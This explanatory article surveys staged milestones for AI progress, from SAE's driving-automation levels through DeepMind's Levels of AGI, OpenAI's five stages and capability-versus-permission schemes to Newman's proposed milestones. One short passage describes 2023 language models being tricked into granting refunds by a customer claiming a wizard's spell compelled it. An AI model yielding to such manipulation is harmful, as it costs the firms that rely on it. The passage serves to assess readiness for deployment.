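# Staged milestones for AI progress, from driver assistance to full automation

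## Driving automation levels and the basic terms

Two kinds of automated car share public roads today. In a Tesla with Autopilot switched on, software steers, brakes and accelerates, while the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over the moment something goes wrong. In a taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, nobody sits at the wheel and the passengers take no part in driving.

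Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over other work in similar stages, from help that a person must check at every step to work that nobody checks. Researchers, companies and forecasters have proposed ordered lists of milestones to track this change. They often cite cars as an early case because the move from driver assistance to driverless taxis happened in public.

### The basic terms

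A milestone is an event or threshold that people define in advance and treat as a sign of how far AI has progressed. "A company carries paying passengers on public streets with nobody at the wheel" is specific enough that two people who disagree about the future of driving could still agree on whether it has happened. "Cars drive themselves" is too vague, because a Tesla owner on a clear motorway might call it true already, while a Waymo passenger who wants to leave the service area might call it false. A staged timeline is a sequence of milestones in an expected order, with or without dates, such as supervised steering on motorways, then driverless taxis in one city, then driverless taxis in most large cities.

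Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Deployment is regular use for real work, with real consequences when the system fails. If engineers send a prototype taxi around a city for a week and the safety driver never touches the wheel, they have shown a capability. Deployment begins when the company sells rides and a mistake can hurt a customer. Tesla's software may well complete some trips without help, but as long as the driver has to watch, Tesla has deployed only driver assistance, and the unaided trip remains a capability. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, places and users after deployment, for example from one operator in one city to several operators in many.

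A leading indicator moves before the change one wants to detect, and a lagging indicator moves after it. If the change is the arrival of driverless taxis in a city, a leading indicator would be how often safety drivers in the test cars have to take over, and a lagging one would be what the city's human taxi drivers earn. The same measure can be either, depending on the change in question. The number of paid driverless rides lags behind the capability to drive a city unaided, but it probably leads any loss of taxi-driving jobs.

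### The six levels

The usual scale for placing the two cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard also known as J3016. SAE is an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. It first published the scale in January 2014, largely adopting the levels of the German Federal Highway Research Institute and adding a sixth, full automation, at the top. The wording below is from the April 2021 edition, which SAE still listed on its site in March 2026. That edition may soon be replaced, since ISO, the international standards body, has marked its technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision, and the German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in August 2023, to produce a successor.

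The levels differ in who performs the driving task, who must take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, and the conditions under which the system works. SAE International uses "driving task" to mean everything a driver does from second to second in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include choosing the destination or departure time, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system, covering roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day.

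| Level | SAE's name | Who performs the driving task | Who takes over on failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System steers or controls speed; driver does the rest | Driver | Stated conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed; driver watches the road and supervises | Driver | Stated conditions |
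| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | A person who stands ready to respond to an alert | Stated conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | Stated conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

Automatic emergency braking leaves a car at Level 0 because it acts only briefly and the driver keeps driving. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, since it holds a speed without responding to traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, is Level 1. Driver assistance, in the broad sense, covers Levels 1 and 2, though SAE uses that name only for Level 1 and calls the two together "driver support". Automated driving covers Levels 3 to 5. The levels apply to individual features rather than whole vehicles. One car could offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway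 assistance and a Level 4 parking feature, and its level at any moment depends on which is running.

Autopilot belongs at Level 2 because it handles both steering and speed but depends on the driver to spot what it misses. Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving, in the form that customers must supervise, also belongs at Level 2, despite its name. Waymo's taxis belong at Level 4, and the trade publication The Robot Report also places them there. Within the service area, the system does all the driving and must bring the car to a safe stop if something breaks. SAE International gives the example of a city-centre vehicle that has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for help.

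SAE warns against calling such a taxi "fully automated", because a person could drive in many places where it could not. That description fits only Level 5, and nobody had built a Level 5 system by late 2025. A car can pull over to wait out a white-out snowstorm and still be Level 5, since an ordinary driver could not get through one either.

A vehicle's automation level depends partly on what any remote worker does, so an empty driver's seat is not enough to determine it. Suppose a taxi stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the taxi to proceed. SAE calls this remote assistance, and the taxi stays at Level 4 because the system still does the driving. If the taxi sometimes needed a remote worker to take over the driving after a failure, it would be a Level 3 vehicle, although it would look the same to a bystander. In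 the interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the standard called the treatment of remote help one of the thorniest issues in the revision and said it was particularly important to companies that run driverless vehicles in bounded city areas.

The level number also leaves out how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have worked at Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, while a Level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads needs much more capable software. The division of labour and the driving conditions are separate scales, which the committee combined into one for simplicity. A usable milestone therefore has to name the domain along with the level. The milestone "the first Level 4 vehicle enters service", for example, was met long before Waymo carried passengers, and meeting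 it gave no information about taxis in city traffic.

### Why the step from Level 2 to Level 3 moves responsibility

Going from Level 2 to Level 3 shifts the job of noticing trouble from the driver to the system. That is a larger change than one more increment of skill, though the level numbers alone don't show it.

At Level 2 the makers accept that some events will escape the system, and the driver has the duty of catching them. At Level 3 that duty ends. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road, and has only to respond to an alert or to an obvious breakdown such as a burst tyre. SAE International compares this state to hearing a telephone ring, which people manage without having kept watch on the telephone. The burden that the driver puts down passes to the system. It must detect that it is about to leave its domain or that one of its parts has failed, give the alert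 in good time, and go on driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. (Responsibility here means a duty in operating the car. SAE's authors describe their levels as technical rather than legal, and who pays after a crash is a question for the law of the place.)

This step requires far more reliable software, because a firm that told its customers to stop watching the road without that reliability would soon be responsible for crashes. But the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, since SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. Two cars could therefore run equally good software at different levels, because one company requires its customers to watch the road and the other does not. A Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even with a safety driver ready to intervene, and someone who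 falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person who is supposed to take over.

A company's announcement that its car is Level 3 or Level 4 is good evidence of what the company intends, but weaker evidence of how well the car drives. Better evidence of that would be the driving record of cars that have nobody ready to correct their mistakes.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She discussed the "classic" approach, in which designers leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Levels 2 and 3 both follow that approach. At Level 2, a person has to keep watching a system that needs no help most of the time. At Level 3, a person whose mind was on something else has to deal with the situation that the software could not handle. Nobody inside a Level 4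 taxi has either job, which suggests that Level 4 in a small domain may be easier to make safe than Level 3 in a large one, though the comparison would depend on the roads.

SAE's standard uses the level numbers only as names, not to indicate merit, sophistication or order of deployment. They are still easy to read as steps, and The Robot Report treats the levels as milestones that start from no automation. Whether cars have reached the levels in order is a separate factual question. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examines how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale. It reports that the scale is widely used, including in the press and in decisions about which car to buy, but that there is a gap between what it offers and what these groups understand and need. It adds that a clearly better scale would be hard to devise.

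### An older scale

Engineers were grading automation well before automated cars were on sale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. Fully autonomous robots were not yet possible, but computers could already give operators modest help, and they wanted terms for the stages in between. At the lowest level, a human does everything. At higher levels, the computer suggests options, then acts if the human approves, then acts unless the human objects in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts alone.

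The ten levels describe who decides and who can veto, with no reference to roads or weather, so people can apply them to almost any job. An article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, for instance, rates new decision-support tools for air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5 on such a scale.

Shneiderman (2020) objects to placing human control and computer autonomy at opposite ends of a single line, where every gain in automation is a loss of human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that designers can aim for high levels of both. If he is right, a staged timeline based only on how much control people have given up will miss some progress, because a system can become more capable while its user keeps as much control as before.

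### Three views of what to watch

One sign of how automated a taxi is can be seen by checking whether anyone is in the driver's seat. AI in general has no equivalent check, and people who want to follow its progress disagree about what to look at.

Some would track AI progress with scales of general capability, which rank systems by how well they perform across many kinds of task. Much of the evidence for these rankings comes from proxy tests, which are easier to score than the real tasks they stand for. A driving test, for example, uses a half-hour route to judge how someone will drive for years. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

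Others would watch deployed systems, because they think regular use with real consequences exposes failures that tests miss. They also think an organisation that removes the human supervisor has something to lose if the system fails.

The remaining view is that automating AI research matters more than either. Unlike better taxi software, AI that did the work of AI researchers might write its own successor. It could then speed up every later milestone and bring on a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. In that case, the most important events could happen inside a few companies, some time before anyone outside saw a change in ordinary work.

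## Scales of general AI capability and autonomy

Arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has arrived often go unresolved because people define the term differently. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because they could do such a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", a standard those chatbots did not meet. People using these two definitions could agree on everything a chatbot can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

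The Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale called Levels of AGI. The chatbots of 2023 reach its first level of general AI, several older definitions of AGI correspond to its second, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is closest to its fourth. People who disagree about what counts as AGI could still agree that a system has reached the first level but not the second.

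A scale like this also lets forecasters say which level they expect by which year, so that others can check their predictions, and lets governments attach rules to a level before any system reaches it. Morris and colleagues, for instance, expect job displacement to become a risk at the third level and the most extreme risks to emerge mainly at the top two. They took the driving levels as their precedent because they thought a standard set of levels had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress in self-driving cars. The precedent is a loose one, because SAE's levels describe who does which part of the driving, while Levels of AGI mostly rates how well a system performs compared with people.

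### How Levels of AGI works

Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them, including the following five. A definition should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, so it need not require consciousness. It should require good performance as well as breadth. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but need not require physical work. It should use tasks that people value in real life, even if those are hard to score. It should also describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

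"Levels of AGI" also argues that a system's level should depend on its potential, not its deployment, because law, ethics and public acceptance can keep a capable system out of use. A level therefore doesn't show whether anyone would trust the system with real work. Performance in practice can also fall short of potential. The paper rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as "Expert" because it drew better than most people, but suggests it might be only "Competent" in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that produced its best results.

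A system's placement depends on its generality and its performance. Generality is either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks). Performance is measured against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in the paper |
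|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
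| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet ("artificial superintelligence") |

Morris and colleagues place AlphaFold at Level 5, or Superhuman Narrow AI. It belongs in the narrow column because it performs a single well-defined task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It counts as superhuman because they judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists.

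ChatGPT, as of September 2023, handled a wide range of tasks, so it belongs in the general column. It was Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A general system earns a level only if it performs at that level on most tasks, so ChatGPT was rated Level 1, Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish the full mixture of levels for each model, which would give users much more information than the overall label does.

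They also judged that a hypothetical car that could drive anywhere, SAE's Level 5, would probably be a narrow system at Level 4 or 5 on their scale. A car could therefore reach the top of the driving scale without becoming any more general.

A separate scale of autonomy describes how people and AI work together. At level 0, a person does everything without AI. At level 1, AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At level 2, it is a consultant that takes on substantial work when asked, such as summarizing a set of documents. At level 3, it is an equal collaborator. At level 4, the AI leads and the person gives guidance, and at level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. This scale is much closer to SAE's than the performance levels are.

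Better systems make higher autonomy workable, but Morris and colleagues stress that nobody has to use the highest level available. A driving school might still want a car with no automation even when cars that can drive themselves anywhere are common, because its pupils have to learn to drive. Their view fits Shneiderman's point that high automation and high human control can go together.

### Where current models stand

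General AI has not moved up a level since 2023, according to published placements. *Do we already have AGI?* (Todd, 2026) notes that a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still places models at Emerging rather than Competent. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind co-wrote both that report and the original paper, so this is probably close to the current view of the scale's designers.

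The models have changed a great deal in that time. Genewein and colleagues list results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Nobody would have expected either from the ChatGPT of 2023, yet both generations of model get the same label. One reason is that the gap between the first two levels is very wide, running from slightly better than an unskilled person to the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The other is the "most tasks" rule, under which a model can become far better at its best subjects without its rating changing. The scale is too coarse to track progress from year to year at the level where all current systems are.

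*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on ten cognitive abilities, with 100% representing a well-educated adult, and puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. According to Todd, GPT-5 was near human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it on speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. *A Definition of AGI* warns that developers can use a model's strengths to work around its weaknesses, making the model look more general than it is. A percentage shows progress within a single DeepMind level, though the total depends on how much weight each ability gets.

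Todd gives a more concrete list of what kept models below Competent when GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were new. The models were worse than almost all humans at running anything that takes more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, dealing with scammers, and learning from long experience. Some of this list is probably already out of date. Todd also chose the tasks, and a different selection could make the models look better or worse.

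The level names are also confusing because other people use them to mean different things. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, published after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Forrester says that "competent AGI" is arriving. It means the first stage of its own four-stage scale, in which a system acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. A system could easily meet that definition without reaching DeepMind's Competent AGI level, which requires matching the median skilled adult across most cognitive work.

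Forrester bases its case partly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar tasks that people find easy. It says the test went from unsolvable to solved in six months, but whether it has been solved depends on the software used to run the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

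### The missing test

Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark for placing a new model on their scale, because choosing the tasks is a very complex job that needs many perspectives. They also hesitate to say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They guess a very high percentage, but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

The scale narrows the argument about what counts as AGI, but people can still disagree about which tasks to test and how many a system must pass. Suppose testers agreed on a hundred tasks, and a model beat the median skilled adult on 80 of them. It would be a Competent AGI if the pass mark were 75, but not if it were 90. Replacing ten of the tasks could also change the result. Morris and colleagues suggest that it is simpler to show that a system has not reached a level, since this only requires finding tasks that people can typically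 do and the system cannot. But if the pass mark is below 100%, a few failures are not enough to show this.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, assesses definitions of AGI by whether they could settle a public dispute. One criterion is whether a definition can become a test whose outcome competent parties would agree on, which requires conditions under which a system would fail. Levels of AGI falls short of this as published, because it supplies percentiles but neither tasks nor a pass mark. (Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says that independent raters still need to try the method. The gap in Levels of AGI does not depend on those scores, since its designers describe it themselves.)

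There are decent reasons to leave the test open. Nobody can list every task that a general system might do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. A fixed public list would also soon end up in training data. But testers who can add tasks after seeing a model's results can also change the standard it has to meet. Aguilera Briones asks for thresholds set in advance, with revisions that apply only to later results. Dated versions of a private benchmark, which would still have to be built, would probably satisfy both sides.

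*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors also include Morris, Legg and Dafoe, starts from the claim that no clear framework exists for measuring such progress. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to an AI system and a large sample of people, under the same conditions, and report the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

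This plan specifies how to test, but it changes what the percentile means. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the comparison group, while Levels of AGI uses adults who have the relevant skill. Most people in the newer sample presumably cannot program, so the 50th percentile on a coding task would be a very low bar. The two groups might differ little on a test of attention or everyday reasoning. Anyone reporting that a model had passed "the human median" would need to specify the comparison group.

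The tests were also unfinished in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and judged the existing benchmarks insufficient for reliable evaluation. They want to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and acknowledge that its measured intelligence will depend on the software around the model, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

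According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Levels of AGI sorts systems into only two categories of generality, and they propose five levels of breadth instead. These would help classify a system that can do a wide range of office work but is useless elsewhere. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses only three levels and describes its own definitions as "high-level and abstract".

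A more basic problem, according to Aguilera Briones, is that these approaches measure three different quantities, so no amount of evidence could reconcile them. *Levels of AGI* measures performance and breadth, *A Definition of AGI* measures a cognitive profile, and the ARC-AGI tests measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. That seems right about the definitions, but it matters less for tracking progress, because a person can follow all three quantities at once. It does count against any claim that a single number can measure how close AI is to being general.

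### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale, which became public in July 2024, orders AI by the kind of work it does. The five stages are chatbots, which converse; reasoners, which solve problems; agents, which take actions for a user; innovators, which help to invent things; and organizations, which can do the work of an entire organization. Fortune (2024) described DeepMind's scale as very different, with no mention of doing an organization's work. It also asked where superintelligence would fit on OpenAI's scale, since OpenAI had talked about systems more intelligent than all humans combined.

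The stages are easy to picture, and they fit how people talk about AI products. But the names don't specify how well a system must do the work, or in how many fields, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a system has reached a stage. One could argue that OpenAI reached the innovator stage in 2026, since Genewein and colleagues credit it with the fluid-flow proof and with hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step. A sceptic could reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that a system that proves theorems may be no use for inventing a drug or an engine.

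OpenAI's use of the term AGI also leaves its position unclear. Aguilera Briones points out that OpenAI's chief executive has publicly questioned whether the term is useful, while the company continues to raise money on the promise of building AGI.

### Numeric gates, robots and permission

In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) objects that ladders of "reasoners", "agents" and "organizations" are descriptive and do not measure how autonomous a system is or whether it can improve itself without supervision. Chojecki's alternative is styled after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilizations by the energy they can use. It runs from AAI-0 (fixed scripts that automate office routines) through AAI-4 (full AGI) to AAI-5 (superintelligence).

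A system gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes, which include autonomy, generality, planning, memory and embodiment. If $r$ is the raw result, $L$ a strong existing baseline and $U$ a target such as the performance of an expert team, the score is

$$x = \frac{r - L}{U - L}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off. If the baseline is 40% and the expert team manages 90%, a system that manages 65% scores 0.5. For generality, the raw result is the share of task families in which the system's average quality reaches a set threshold.

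Chojecki then combines the axes with a weighted geometric mean, which lowers the scores of systems with uneven abilities. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0.1 on the tenth gets about 0.72, where an ordinary average would give 0.82. A zero on any weighted axis makes a geometric mean zero. The rating of a chatbot with no body could therefore depend heavily on how its assessors handle embodiment.

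Testers measure self-improvement separately by scoring a system before and after it revises itself, then subtracting any change in a frozen copy's score on the same tests. If the revised system goes from 0.50 to 0.60 while the frozen copy goes from 0.50 to 0.53, the measured self-improvement is 0.07. Another factor records how much of the proposing, carrying out and checking of the revision the system did without people. To pass a level's gate, a system must reach thresholds on the axes and on its rate of self-improvement, and show that it can maintain its skills when its environment changes and expand them on its own.

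This is the most explicit of the proposals, and two groups that accepted its settings could in principle check each other's results. The numbers depend on the choice of baselines, targets and weights. Chojecki uses synthetic experiments to illustrate where present systems would fall. The paper proves that an AAI-3 agent eventually becomes AAI-5 under certain conditions, including that it improves fast enough, but the proof cannot show whether any real system would meet those conditions.

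*Levels of AGI* treats physical work as optional, but *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) sets out five levels for robots, modelled on the driving levels. An L1 robot does one task reliably, such as grasping objects. An L2 robot breaks an instruction into simple actions, such as grasping and then cutting. An L3 robot handles very different kinds of task but is unreliable on new ones. An L4 robot handles a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, and an L5 robot can meet a wide range of daily needs and understands people socially. Each level also has requirements for the robot's senses, speed of response and human-like cognition. After reviewing the published work, Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. GraspVLA, for example, could grasp objects under new lighting and against new backgrounds, but could not do any other task.

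The comparison with driving is weak on human supervision, which is what matters most in the driving levels. Wang and Sun liken their L3 to complex driving under human monitoring, and their L4 to driving that still needs a little human intervention. In SAE's standard, the driver stops monitoring at Level 3, and a Level 4 system handles its own failures. Wang and Sun's L3 robot is therefore closer to a Tesla on Autopilot than to a Level 3 car in the supervision it needs. Their scale ranks robots by skill and breadth, so someone who read its numbers as driving levels would overestimate how far people can leave the robots unsupervised.

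Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, keep the two apart. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and their scheme is for deciding how much freedom to give AI agents inside a large firm. Capability levels C1 to C5 describe what an agent can do, from recognizing patterns when someone calls on it (C1) to running entire operations (C5). Allowed levels A1 to A5 describe what it may do:

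- A1: it carries out a single bounded task when a person invokes it.
- A2: it recommends, and people do the work.
- A3: it carries out multi-step work under supervision, with human approval, a way to undo its actions or some other safeguard.
- A4: people set the goal and the limits in advance, and do not approve each step.
- A5: people set policies, and the agent makes its own decisions within them.

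Reviewers first assess an agent's capability, which limits the level it can be allowed. A C4 agent, such as an advanced coding agent, can have at most A4. Reviewers then choose a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the firm should redesign the application instead of deploying it. Changes that a coding agent saves to a version-control system can usually be reversed, so A3 may be reasonable. Commands sent to a chemical plant cannot be taken back, so reviewers might hold an agent that sends them to A2, however capable it is. Zheng and colleagues describe a data-engineering agent, already in use, that they rated as highly capable but deliberately restricted to a lower allowed level. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

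Distinguishing capability from autonomy also helps in interpreting evidence about AI at work. If all of a firm's AI agents work under supervision, the software may be weak or the firm may be cautious, and only a separate record of capability would show which.

| Scale | What it orders | How someone tests a level | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Skill and breadth; autonomy separately | Percentiles of skilled adults, with no agreed tasks or pass mark | Nobody appointed; its designers gave approximate placements |
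| OpenAI's five stages (Fortune) | Kind of work, with rising autonomy | By matching a system to the stage's description | No outside judge named |
| Kardashev-style scale (Chojecki) | Ten axes, including autonomy and breadth, plus self-improvement | Numeric thresholds on a set of benchmarks | In principle, anyone who runs the tests and accepts the settings |
| Robot levels (Wang and Sun) | Physical skill and breadth | By comparing published robots with written requirements | The two researchers, from a literature review |
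| Enterprise levels (Zheng and colleagues) | Capability and permission, separately | Capability review, then a risk assessment | The firm that deploys the agent |

The last column matters because some of these judges have a stake in the result. DeepMind and OpenAI both build systems that their own scales would rate, and either could benefit considerably from a higher level. Aguilera Briones wants anyone who adopts a definition to ask who wrote it, who certifies the result and who may change the rules, but does not treat a stake in the result as proof that the definition is wrong. ExxonMobil also judges its own agents, but it has more reason to be careful because, as their user, it would have to deal with the damage if it gave one too much freedom. Burnell and colleagues propose that an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results. That would remove much of the worry about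 companies grading themselves, once there is a finished set of tests to audit.

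## The case for tracking deployed systems

Levels of AGI and most similar scales rate an AI system by what it can do in tests. Some people would rather track which systems organisations rely on for real work. A test covers the part of a job that is easy to score. A company that uses a system also has to deal with everything else, such as cases that come up once in ten thousand, the cost of mistakes, and whether the system costs less than the people it replaces. If a company has relied on a system for a couple of years, with nobody quietly redoing its work, the system can very probably do the job. A high test score is weaker evidence, because the job may depend on things the test left out.

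The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The health-software company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input predicts sepsis very well in old records, because doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, but it does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed that the patient is ill.

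Hospitals were using this tool, so deploying a system shows only that someone expected it to work. The useful evidence is how the system performs afterwards and whether anyone would drop it if it performed badly.

Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, writes that patients get confused, forget things and misunderstand, and that their records are often wrong or incomplete. Tests of medical AI tend to leave these problems out. Poor data was one of the biggest problems in a project he worked on around 2010, yet as far as he can tell, researchers who report impressive results from language models usually assume that the data is perfect. Researchers rarely study whether a tool has helped anyone in practice.

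### What makes a good milestone

Steve Newman, a software engineer, took up the problem in 2023 in *Toward Better AI Milestones*, on the blog now called Second Thoughts. He describes a cycle that has repeated for decades. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, someone else writes a program that passes it, and once people understand how the program works, they decide that the test never required intelligence after all. Then come the complaints about moving goalposts. Newman thinks that many of the goalposts were in the wrong place to begin with, and he wants a milestone to meet four criteria:

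- It is clearly defined and straightforward to evaluate.
- It indicates real impact on the economy and society.
- It concerns the question of interest directly, instead of using an easier question as a proxy.
- Nobody can meet it with a degenerate solution, meaning a fluke or trick that satisfies the wording but not the intention.

Many past milestones were proxy tests. Early computer scientists used chess to test whether a machine could reason, because chess ability is easier to judge than reasoning. But programs turned out to be able to play chess well without any general ability to reason, by searching through possible moves and rating positions with rules of thumb.

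More recently, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they practise. But the exam gives candidates all the facts they need, while a practising lawyer has to find out the facts, keep track of a client's affairs for months and avoid citing cases that don't exist. Newman argues that GPT-4 lacked the memory, reliable reasoning and factual accuracy to do this work.

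Narayanan and Kapoor use the same example and add that a better exam might not help much, because testers who want clear scores will tend to choose tasks that matter less. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing has no single right answer, since reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more.

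Newman's example of a degenerate solution is Racter, a simple special-purpose program that met the milestone "an AI writes a published book" in 1984 with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poetry. Readers were interested because a computer had written it, and it probably wouldn't have been published otherwise. A single odd case like this can meet any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time". Tracking deployed systems gives some protection, because customers rarely keep paying for a novelty.

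### How Newman's milestones have fared

Newman proposed nine milestones, which he called "only partially baked". AI has made the most obvious progress on the one for original mathematics. To count, a result has to come from a general-purpose system and be good enough for, say, a competitive journal, without any credit for the novelty of having an AI author. Newman also wanted several results, since the first few might be luck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. This adds to the results that Genewein and colleagues list. If outside mathematicians confirm even a modest share of these, AI has met the mathematics milestone. Newman treats scientific discoveries and engineering designs as separate milestones, which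 seems right because proofs are much easier to check.

Newman thought only two of his ideas met all four criteria. One was acing the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and the other was doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Models that can settle open problems can very probably ace the Putnam. But it was an odd choice, because nobody pays for Putnam solutions and a timed competition is a proxy for mathematical research, much as the bar exam is a proxy for legal practice.

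The laundry milestone requires a robot to work in a home that neither it nor its developers have seen, with only the help a house-sitter would get. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting those parts is real work, but a factory can arrange its line to suit the robot. Newman specified a random house to exclude that kind of help, so the Mercedes result does not meet his milestone.

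Another of his milestones is a scale based on whether an AI can complete a software project that would take a skilled programmer an hour, a day or a month. In 2023, coding assistants managed tasks of a few minutes. Current models are probably well past that. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that when testers let GPT-6 Astra run code while it played puzzle games, it wrote its own tools for each game, including route-finders and sometimes small software libraries. It seems much less clear that current models could complete a month-long project, since Todd's list of weaknesses in early 2026 still included work that lasts more than a couple of days.

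Newman also asked whether businesses would let an AI talk to an upset customer and decide on a refund, with no more oversight than a human employee gets. The language models of 2023 were too easy to fool. A customer could claim to be a wizard whose spell compelled a refund, and the model might comply. Firms that handed over such decisions would be risking their own money on the assumption that these tricks no longer worked. This is a good milestone, but the usual adoption surveys can't show whether it has been reached, because they record whether a firm uses AI and not what it lets the AI decide. It would be more useful to know the largest refund that an AI may approve alone.

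The milestone "AI displaces workers in job X" has to be judged separately for each job. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, had seen substantial job losses. Newman expected displacement to lag behind capability in many jobs because of regulation and ordinary friction. He also expected some firms to deploy AI before it was ready, so some job losses would come too early to be good evidence of what AI can do.

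### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

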